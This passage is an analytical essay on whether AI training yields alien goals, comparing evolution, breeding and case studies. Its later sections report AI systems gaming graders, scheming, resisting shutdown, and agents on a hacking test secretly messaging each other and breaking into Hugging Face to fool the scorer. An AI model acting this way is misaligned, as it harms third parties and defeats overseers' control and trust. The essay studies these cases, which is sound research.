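Nobody watching early humans would have predicted ice cream, but it is not hard to explain afterwards. In Quintin Pope's account, ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt left more descendants, so selection built brains with circuits that respond to those foods with a reward. When a child eats ice cream, these circuits make her more inclined to eat it again. Companies make money from foods that have this effect, so they produce more of them.

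The example therefore supports the claim that an AI's goals will be hard to foresee in detail, but gives much less support to the claim that they will have no discernible link to training. Nuts, sugar and sex all contributed directly to survival or reproduction, and no animal is known to have evolved a desire for something as unrelated to either as titanium cubes. In an online discussion of the book, one reader said that a taste for ice cream is a slightly odd result for a species that needed berries, and that a very alien result would be a whole life devoted to eating as much sugar as the body can survive.

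A goal whose origin we can trace can still be alien. The even-numbered answers in the first section were an example, and a powerful system with a squirrel's urge to hoard might fill warehouses with something nobody wants, for reasons researchers could fully explain. Pessimists can also say that ice cream is a mild case because people have had modern technology for only a short time. On their view, a mind with more options can follow a proxy further from the original goal. Human history partly fits this view, but it does not show what happens to a mind with vastly more options than ours.

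It isn't clear how far people have strayed from what natural selection favoured. Yudkowsky and Soares say that most people care about friendship and children, and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, but not about their genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that selection only ever favoured passing on heritable traits. An animal that filled its cells with extra copies of its DNA would gain no evolutionary advantage. Most people want many people like themselves to exist in the future, and their supposedly misdirected drives led to an industrial civilisation and a population explosion. Another commenter answered that humans have many more children than chance would produce and many fewer than they could. This seems a fair description, and an AI that served its developers' intentions equally loosely might be dangerous without being alien.

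### What selection shapes and what gradient descent shapes

Pope's main objection is that natural selection and gradient descent act on different things. He says human and machine learning both have three levels.

| Level | In a person | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what is learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Applies it to the situation | Brain activity | Activity in the network |

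Natural selection acts on the genome, while gradient descent acts on a network's weights. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Selection then makes one small change to the population's mix of genes, and what each brain learned is lost when it dies unless culture passes it on. Pope compares using selection to make humans value genetic fitness to landing a plane at a chosen airport when you can only alter the shape of its fuselage before take-off and don't know where the airport is.

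He also rejects the usual story that humans were trained on the savannah and are being tested in modern life. A person born today has a new brain that learns from modern rewards, including ice cream, so her own training reinforced her liking for it. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for doing things they don't want. He admits that this is difficult, because developers often use a reward function that was itself trained, and nobody knows exactly what it will reward.

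Pope concludes that human evolution provides no evidence that AIs will fail to share our values. He imagines a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because the company fits landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers, whose cars have no landmines, can learn nothing from this about their own fuel tanks. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that he and other sceptics do not propose to dismiss evidence on this basis in other fields, and that doing so would make no sense.

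The car example works because the landmines explain all the explosions. If the genome's indirect control over the brain explains all the differences between what selection favoured and what people want, Pope is right and the analogy has no force. But if some of the differences arose because selection acted only on outward results, they do bear on AI, since developers mostly judge outward results too. Pope's objection is weaker against the squirrel than against ice cream, because the squirrel's urge to hoard is largely innate. Selection shaped that urge itself, not just a learning process that later produced it. The squirrel still differs from a language model, though, because it lacks concepts.

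Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection and gradient descent differ in this way, but they think the difference makes AIs less like us. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the supplement, they point out that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. At two bytes each, the 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up over a thousand times as much space. A genome that small could not store a complete guide to lying, and our ancestors had to seem honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Genes for genuine friendliness were a simple way to make creatures that looked friendly. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so it is under less pressure to find that simple solution.

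This argument partly undermines the analogy it is meant to refine. If a narrow genome is why humans became honest, then the results of natural selection depend heavily on a feature that AI training lacks, and the same could be true of the proxies. Yudkowsky and Soares add that rerunning evolution from jellyfish would almost certainly not produce human values again, and that lions kill other lions' cubs. This is evidence that human feelings are not inevitable, but not about what a system that learns from human writing will be like.

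Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, defends the similarity on mathematical grounds. Under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait *z* follows the slope of fitness *W*, just as gradient descent changes a weight *θ* to reduce the error *L*:

E[Δ*z*] ∝ ∂*W*/∂*z*  and  Δ*θ* ∝ −∂*L*/∂*θ*.

Natural selection and training both take small steps in whichever direction improves the result. But Pope objects that selection changes heritable traits (*z*), which affect how a brain will learn, while training changes weights (*θ*), which are part of what the network has learned. So the two processes can follow the same rule and still have very different control over what a mind ends up wanting.

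*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues for comparing the genome with computer code that people write. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a system as broadly capable as a person.) The best version of the pessimists' case uses a similar comparison, and it is the best because it accepts Pope's three levels. One participant in an online debate imagined a designer called Ev, who built the human brain 100,000 years ago to maximise reproduction. She gave it a good learning algorithm and sensible rewards, such as pleasure in sugar and aversion to injury, tested it on the savannah, and then left people alone. She would now find them taking Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, exploring video game landscapes from their sofas, and caring intensely about Jupiter's position in the sky.

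Ev chose each reward for a good reason, yet how people turned out would still surprise her. The comparison suggests that developers who design an AI's rewards carefully will still not know what it will value once it can invent technology and act without supervision. But Ev had no way to correct people after the savannah, and the outcome might have been different if she had watched every generation and changed the rewards. Most of the surprises can also be traced to drives she installed, although some, such as a passion for astrology, are harder to explain.

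### Breeders who watch the results

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training, because developers can shape training deliberately. He suggests animal breeding instead. If people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks the descendants would quite likely have those traits, at least across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully continued the programme, he thinks it might not go wrong until their descendants' abilities were very far beyond those of current humans.

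Dogs are the obvious example of selective breeding. They have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and seeing a human face raises their oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. One advocate of the comparison argues that training should do better than breeding, because a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation while gradient descent adjusts every weight after each batch of examples. Developers can also choose what to reward, whereas people often find cruelty or cheating rewarding. The critics' best case combines this control with the concepts a model already has from pretraining. Developers can find situations where the proxy and the goal diverge and reward only the goal, which natural selection never did.

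In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich use domestication to answer a different evolutionary argument, Dan Hendrycks's claim that competition will make AIs selfish by favouring the systems that are best at surviving and spreading. They reply that selection produces selfishness when it is blind, whereas people decide which AI systems to copy. But they warn that domesticated AIs would not necessarily be safe, since some people breed dogs to be vicious and armies may want lethal machines. They also consider an AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They say this case presupposes that the AI is already selfish, so it cannot explain how selection made it so. That answers Hendrycks, but not someone who thinks training could produce a hidden motive in some other way.

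A MIRI staff member, giving a personal view, replied to the breeding comparison with the example of tigers, which are bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Selection acted on what the prey could see, so the coat was free to vary in ways they couldn't. AI developers may similarly fail to notice features that will matter later. Breeders also have the advantage of starting with dogs, whose traits people know well and which can change only so much. Even so, breeders who wanted pugs got dogs that struggle to breathe. The staff member thinks AIs are far less constrained than dogs, so training could change them in many more ways that nobody is watching.

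A tiger's prey don't notice that it is orange, but a person with normal colour vision would see it at once. Whether developers are more like the prey or the person depends on their tests, which at present often miss even familiar planted behaviours. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that developers can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want, and that nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. Post-training also starts from a model already shaped by pretraining. If the persona account is right, pretraining provides a set of human-like characters whose traits tend to come together, and developers can work from these as a breeder works from a dog. If it is wrong, developers are starting from something they have never properly examined.

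Breeding can also succeed and still leave a problem. The advocate of the dog comparison concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners who would love them and play with them more than we do. The dogs' goal would be easy for people to understand, but achieving it would be a disaster for humanity.

### What people could check

Several of these disagreements are factual and could be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares say that natural selection favours simple solutions much more sharply than gradient descent does, while Pope sees no particular reason to expect a difference if both were training the same kind of network. Researchers could train matched networks with each method, and could add a version in which a small "genome" has to generate all the weights. To test the tiger argument, they could train a model to change one trait and then check for unintended changes in many others.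 They could also reward a proxy and a goal together, then reward only the goal in cases where the two diverge, and count how many such cases it takes before the model follows the goal in new situations.

Other disagreements are about what to compare AI training with. Gradient descent can be classed with natural selection as an optimisation process, or with breeding or childhood learning. No experiment can show which class is right, because AI training resembles each of them in some respects. One participant in the debate complained that such arguments turn into "reference class tennis". Another, who likes the evolution analogy, said it is useful for drawing attention to features of AI training that make misalignment more likely, and that once you have noticed them you can stop thinking about evolution and think about AI. Anyone who takes that advice has to show that a feature such as judging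 by outward results produces strange goals in trained networks, where researchers can study proxies by experiment instead of reconstructing evolutionary history.

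## What strange behaviour in trained models is evidence of

People on both sides of the dispute cite odd things that trained networks have done. Such an incident supports the forecast of alien goals only if it is more likely to come from a system with alien goals than from one with human-like goals. Three questions help in judging this:

- Is the system's goal odd, or only its wording or its way of processing information?
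- Can researchers trace the oddity to the data, rewards or procedure of training?
- Would someone who expected human-like goals have predicted it?

Odd wording alone is poor evidence of what a system pursues. If researchers can trace an oddity to its cause, they have some hope of removing it and predicting others like it, though a goal with a known cause can still be alien. If people who expect AIs to have human-like goals would have predicted an incident, it isn't evidence against their view.

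### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used rewards to train agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. The levels varied greatly, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

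Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels and the intended goal does not. To distinguish it from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the path *τ* that an agent takes through a level. In one, the agent pursues some reward function *R*. In the other, it is a mere device that follows a fixed rule *d* and aims at nothing:

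p_agent(*τ*) = Σ over *R* of p(*τ* | *R*) η(*R*)

p_device(*τ*) = Σ over *d* of p(*τ* | *d*) η(*d*)

Here η is the weight that each reward function or rule has before anyone sees the path. An agent has misgeneralised if it earns little reward in the new levels while, on average, the first explanation fits its paths better than the second. The probability that the agent has a particular goal *R* is then proportional to p(*τ* | *R*) η(*R*), so it depends on the starting weights, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. Running right and running towards a tall wall both explained the CoinRun agents' behaviour, and the researchers needed further experiments to settle on running right.

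The mistake was easy to reduce. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level went for coins anywhere. Many strange rules would also have fitted those training levels but differed from "get the coin" elsewhere, and the agents learned none of them.

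In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the correction took more work. They trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In a further maze, they rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. It is hard to call either choice strange, because the agent couldn't have learned from its training whether colour or shape mattered.

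An agent can often succeed at a task while pursuing the wrong goal. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023), trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and getting stuck less often. An agent can collect the coin more than half the time without aiming at it, because the coin is often in its way.

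Nobody wants to be at the right-hand edge of a screen for its own sake, but people can easily see why the agent learned to go there, and a child who had played only those levels might do the same. The experiments show that training on a correct reward can produce a wrong goal. They don't test the view that training on human writing makes an AI's goals human-like, because these agents learned from pixels and points, not text.

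### From insecure code to general villainy

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a narrow set of 6,000 requests for computer code paired with answers that contained security holes. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, including talk of harming people and taking over the world. A copy trained on secure code did not. The persona account explains this effect, called emergent misalignment, as a change in the character the model plays.

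Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated this at OpenAI with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects, and got the same effect. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a reasoning model by reward, which gives the model a score for each answer but no example to copy. They concluded that general badness must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. "Be a bad character" may therefore be a simpler rule to learn than "give bad advice about cars and be decent otherwise".

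To look for that concept, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They picked the thousand whose activity had risen most after the bad training, strengthened each one in the original model, and kept the ten that most reliably controlled the misbehaviour. They read the texts that activated those features only after choosing them. The feature with the strongest effect was the one described earlier, which also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Some of the badly trained reasoning models wrote in their private reasoning that they had a "bad boy persona". After insecure-code training, 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

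Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked which human texts such features come from. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Afterwards, 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model could raise that share to 62 per cent, and weakening one in a badly behaved model could lower it to about 1 per cent. They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features, and found stories about villains and domination.

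Human villains seem to explain what the model turns into, but they do not yet explain why some training data cause this change and other data don't. Vetter and colleagues found that models trained on the villain documents themselves did not reliably become misaligned, whereas models trained on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same material did. Wang and colleagues similarly found that text by humans caused broad misalignment only in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent.

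The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed it in GPT-4o, then trained twelve open models on insecure code and judged more than a million answers. Only two of the twelve became misaligned in both of two training runs, and three more did so in one. The two consistent cases both had over 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four models it tested, two from OpenAI and two from Qwen. The results are compatible, since the Qwen models also had over 200 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the misbehaviour usually began late, when the model had already learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. These findings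 give no reason to expect less trouble from larger models, which were affected most consistently.

"Misalignment" covers different kinds of behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight open models and thirteen sets of training data, points out that two models with the same misalignment rate may misbehave in entirely different ways. Vetter and colleagues found similar variation within one model. Strengthening one feature produced a megalomaniac who wanted the world to worship him, another produced strict rules about how men and women should behave, and a third produced the rhetoric of a mass movement.

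All of these are familiar human types, and a system that plays them has a bad goal but not an alien one. Someone who expected human-like goals would have predicted that a model that went wrong would resemble a human villain, but would have had no particular reason to predict that training on bad code would be enough to cause this. Marks and colleagues set out the persona account after Betley and colleagues' discovery, so its success in explaining it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

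### Loving cats because of numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, looks much less human. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw out any continuation containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student", a second copy of the same model, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before, and may add a pun about purring.

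A neural network can pick up a love of cats by training on lists of numbers, though a person could not. This may be because all the network's knowledge shares the same weights. On one hypothesis, an adjustment that makes a certain number more likely unavoidably makes certain words more likely too. Other researchers found that the student model picks up the preference from the places in the lists where it would have chosen different digits from the teacher model that wrote them. When they left those places out of the training, the student no longer picked up the preference.

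Nief and colleagues argue that in the open models they tested, the effect depends on a shortcut in the training. Most experimenters fine-tune open models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, whose size is called its rank. Students picked up the preference at middling ranks but much less at low or high ones, and when the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the instruction that opened each conversation. When the test began with the same instruction as the training, a student whose teacher preferred wolves mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of its answers, up from 8.9 per cent before training. With no opening instruction, it mentioned them in 12.9 per cent.

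This may not account for every case. Cloud and colleagues got the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. Nief and colleagues say OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes the service as training all the weights. If that description is right, the effect in OpenAI's models has some other cause.

Only the way the student acquires its preference is strange, since people love cats and wolves too. The experiment does show that someone who reads every line of a training set may still not foresee what the model will learn from it, so it is evidence about how well developers can predict a model's goals. The student's goal depends on the teacher, and a student could presumably pick up a love of staples as easily as a love of cats. Subliminal learning would therefore spread alien goals if they already existed, but it gives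 no reason to think that they do.

### Odd words

In the months after it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that its models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Two thirds of the mentions of goblins were in answers in a "Nerdy" style, which users could select and which made up only 2.5 per cent of all answers. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per answer in the Nerdy style as elsewhere.

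OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage playful, nerdy answers. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company examined, this reward gave higher scores to answers with goblins or gremlins than to answers to the same problem without them. The company applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit, because developers reuse a model's answers as examples for further training. The habit also included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy style in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and had a stronger goblin habit than its predecessor.

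The models' verbal tic about goblins is hardly a goal, since nothing suggests that they would have tried to bring goblins about. Still, the models did learn a proxy, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Like the taste for ice cream, the proxy was easy to explain once someone looked into it, and goblins come from human stories.

The words in some reasoning traces are harder to explain. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of scheming that included chains of thought full of odd vocabulary. Carlsmith writes that these passages gave him a fairly creepy sense of a strange, alien mind, though he thinks how to interpret them is an open question. Readers who have to guess what the words mean will have trouble telling what the model's goal was.

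The language drift that Sullivan and Koller studied could produce such words whatever the model's goals are, so the words barely change the odds that those goals are alien. But they make the goals harder to check, because most of what outsiders know about the motives of recent systems, including in the most serious incident so far, comes from reading their reasoning.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

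In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

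Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. The obvious guess was that they wanted the answers to the test, but they had already worked out how to produce a correct answer for any task. From a paper about the test, they had got the idea that the scorer would also read their records and reject any answer they had reached in the wrong way. They were mistaken, since OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind.

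Wijk and colleagues had AI systems sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Useful infrastructure or passwords in general | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 per cent of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and roughly 30 per cent mainly wanted to find solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

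Most of this behaviour is recognisably human. The agents worried about faking their working, as students who had got hold of exam answers might. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by legitimate means. One of these reasoned that the attack was out of bounds, but that it should continue because its task could not be done and its peers were taking part. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes agents pressing each other "in a very human way" to give up their own chances for the good of the group, which several did. A few agents held back on ethical grounds. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access.

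But these agents learned to reason from human writing, so their reasons would probably sound human whatever was driving them. Their stated motives are better evidence when their conduct matches them, as it did when agents gave up their own runs for others. It is also unclear what the agents would have wanted without a test. They may have wanted to get the scorer to pass them for its own sake, or as a way to carry out an instruction to complete a task.

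Nobody outside OpenAI has traced these motives to particular training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether specific training runs reinforced such behaviour. One lead is OpenAI's statement, mentioned in Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report, that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If this kind of cooperation ever raised their scores, training would have strengthened it.

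Someone who expected human-like goals could have predicted that agents facing an unfair test would cheat, and perhaps side with one another. So could someone who expected training by reward to make systems care about their scores. Cotra, who knows the field well, had guessed wrong about the motive before she saw the records. She also thinks the incident was more than halfway from the petty cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, so the recognisable motives did not reassure her.

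### Counting the good surprises too

Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often learn from a model's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations but not from its good behaviour. For example, they treat the threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users in 2023 as evidence that aligning AI is hard, but they don't treat the rarity of such episodes as evidence that it is easy. He allows that a person may consistently treat none of these cases as evidence and use them only to illustrate a view she holds for other reasons, but if she counts the bad cases as evidence, she has to count the good ones too.

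This follows from the rules of probability. If *E* is the event that a model does something bizarre in its first year and *H* is the hypothesis that its goals are alien, then

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) P(not *E*).

If a bizarre incident during the year would raise the probability that an AI's goals are alien, a year without one must lower it, because the probability at the start of the year is an average of its two possible values at the end, weighted by how likely each is.

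A bizarre incident and the absence of one needn't change the probability of alien goals by the same amount. Suppose that a model has a 30 per cent chance of a bizarre incident in a year if its goals are alien and a 10 per cent chance if they are human-like, and that you start at even odds. An incident raises the probability of alien goals to 75 per cent, and a year without one lowers it to about 44 per cent. On these invented figures, five models without an incident would outweigh one with an incident, if the models were independent. Models from one company share data and methods, so they aren't independent, and five of them provide less evidence than five independent models would.

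Carlsmith thinks there is a good deal of reassuring evidence, including how well today's assistants behave on unfamiliar inputs. He says that generalising in this way is effectively what it means to be human-like. In the misbehaviour that had come to light by late 2025, he finds that models had deceived people or resisted shutdown to serve goals such as helpfulness, because they had slipped into another recognisable persona, or to finish a task. Some may also have come to value power or survival for its own sake. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of something strange, though he warned that this could change fast. The Hugging Face attack was far larger than any case he had to consider, but on the investigators' evidence it belongs with the cases of models trying to finish a task.

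Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that good conduct under observation is poor evidence about later, more capable systems, which will have options that today's models lack. Bengio and colleagues' warning that models increasingly recognise tests supports this, and so does *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which reports experiments on models fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests, even when much of the mixture was insecure code. But they gave more misaligned answers when the conversation opened with an instruction about coding, and the number of these answers rose with the amount of insecure code in the mixture.

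This is a sound reason to give less weight to good behaviour, but also to bad behaviour. Suppose, in the example above, that systems with alien goals learn to hide them so well that a bizarre incident has a probability of only 12 per cent. A quiet year then lowers the probability of alien goals from 50 per cent to about 49, but an incident raises it only to about 55, because alien systems are hardly more likely than the others to produce one. Someone who holds that observed behaviour reveals almost nothing about a system's goals can't also treat the goblins as strong evidence that those goals are alien.

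The reply is more convincing if we separate bad goals from alien ones. Bad conduct under observation is much stronger evidence about a system's goals than good conduct, because a system with bad goals has a motive to behave well while people are watching, but a system with good goals has hardly any motive to behave badly. This is a reason to worry about AI systems in general, but not to think their goals are alien, since an embezzling bookkeeper also has a motive to behave well while watched.

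The argument from capability also has some evidence behind it. Training on insecure code had no consistent effect on models below about 200 billion weights, so a researcher who had tested only small models would have wrongly predicted that large ones would be unaffected. But the large models that were affected still acted like human villains, and nobody has yet shown that goals become less human-like as models grow.

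### Which oddities people get to see

Adding up good and bad cases can mislead, because people may not hear about both equally. A company has little reason to announce that its model answered a billion questions sensibly. One model's mentions of goblins made news because they were funny, and OpenAI measured them only because a safety researcher who had seen a few asked for the word to be included in a check. If training had rewarded a dull phrase instead, perhaps nobody would have looked.

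Schreiber and Goldstein show how much this kind of selection can matter within one study. The best-known figure for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o is 20 per cent, the share of misaligned answers to eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after the fact because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the share was 6 per cent. The effect is real on either list, since a copy of the model trained on secure code did not show it, but the first figure makes it look more than three times as common as the second does.

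Selective publication therefore makes models look stranger than they are, but a second kind of selection makes them look more human. Carlsmith takes some comfort from the recognisable concepts that researchers find inside networks, but warns of serious selection effects in that evidence, because researchers can only report concepts that they recognise. Vetter and colleagues chose which features to test partly by reading descriptions and picking out those about jailbreaks, deception or mockery. Most of the 200 features that had changed most in each model were about other things, such as the structure of a prompt.

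The researchers checked whether choosing recognisable features had misled them. In each of three models, they strengthened 50 features picked at random from the same 200. These caused coherent misalignment at most 0.2 per cent of the time on average, against 2 to 5 per cent for the features they had chosen. So the recognisable features were the ones that mattered for this behaviour, at least when features were strengthened one at a time.

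However, these studies selected which strange behaviour to count. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malice towards people or encouraged something illegal or unethical. They treated satirical or absurd answers as incoherent and replaced incoherent answers with new ones. Vetter and colleagues also counted only coherent answers as misaligned. After training on bad security advice, 27 per cent of their Llama model's answers were misaligned and another 18 per cent were incoherent. Much of that 18 per cent is probably just damage from the training. But if a model wanted something no human would understand, its answers might well look incoherent to a grader checking for human vices, and they would not be counted as misaligned.

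Researchers could reduce both kinds of selection by fixing their questions in advance, reporting ordinary results along with odd ones, and having someone read a random sample of the answers that graders throw away. Until they do, the record of strange incidents is a poor guide to how often models are strange, and the record of human-like features is a poor guide to how much of a model is human-like. For the six cases here, the answers to the three questions are these:

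| Case | What is odd? | Traced to training? | Would someone expecting human-like goals have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agents run past the coin | The goal, though people can easily see how it arose | Yes: in training, the coin was always at the end | No prediction either way, since the agents learned nothing from human text |
| Insecure code makes a model hostile | The leap from code to hostility; the hostile goals are human | Partly: the villains come from human text, but it is unclear why only some data bring them out | The kind of villain, yes; the leap, no |
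| A love of cats passes through numbers | The route, not the preference | Partly: it depends on the training method in open models, and the cause in OpenAI's models is unsettled | No |
| Strange words in reasoning | The wording | Not shown, though rewarding only final answers could produce it | No, but it is compatible with human-like goals |
| Goblins | The wording | Yes: a reward for a nerdy style | No, although the goblins come from human stories |
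| Hugging Face agents try to fool a scorer | The scale of the effort more than the goal | Not yet | Cheating and loyalty to peers, yes; the scale, no |
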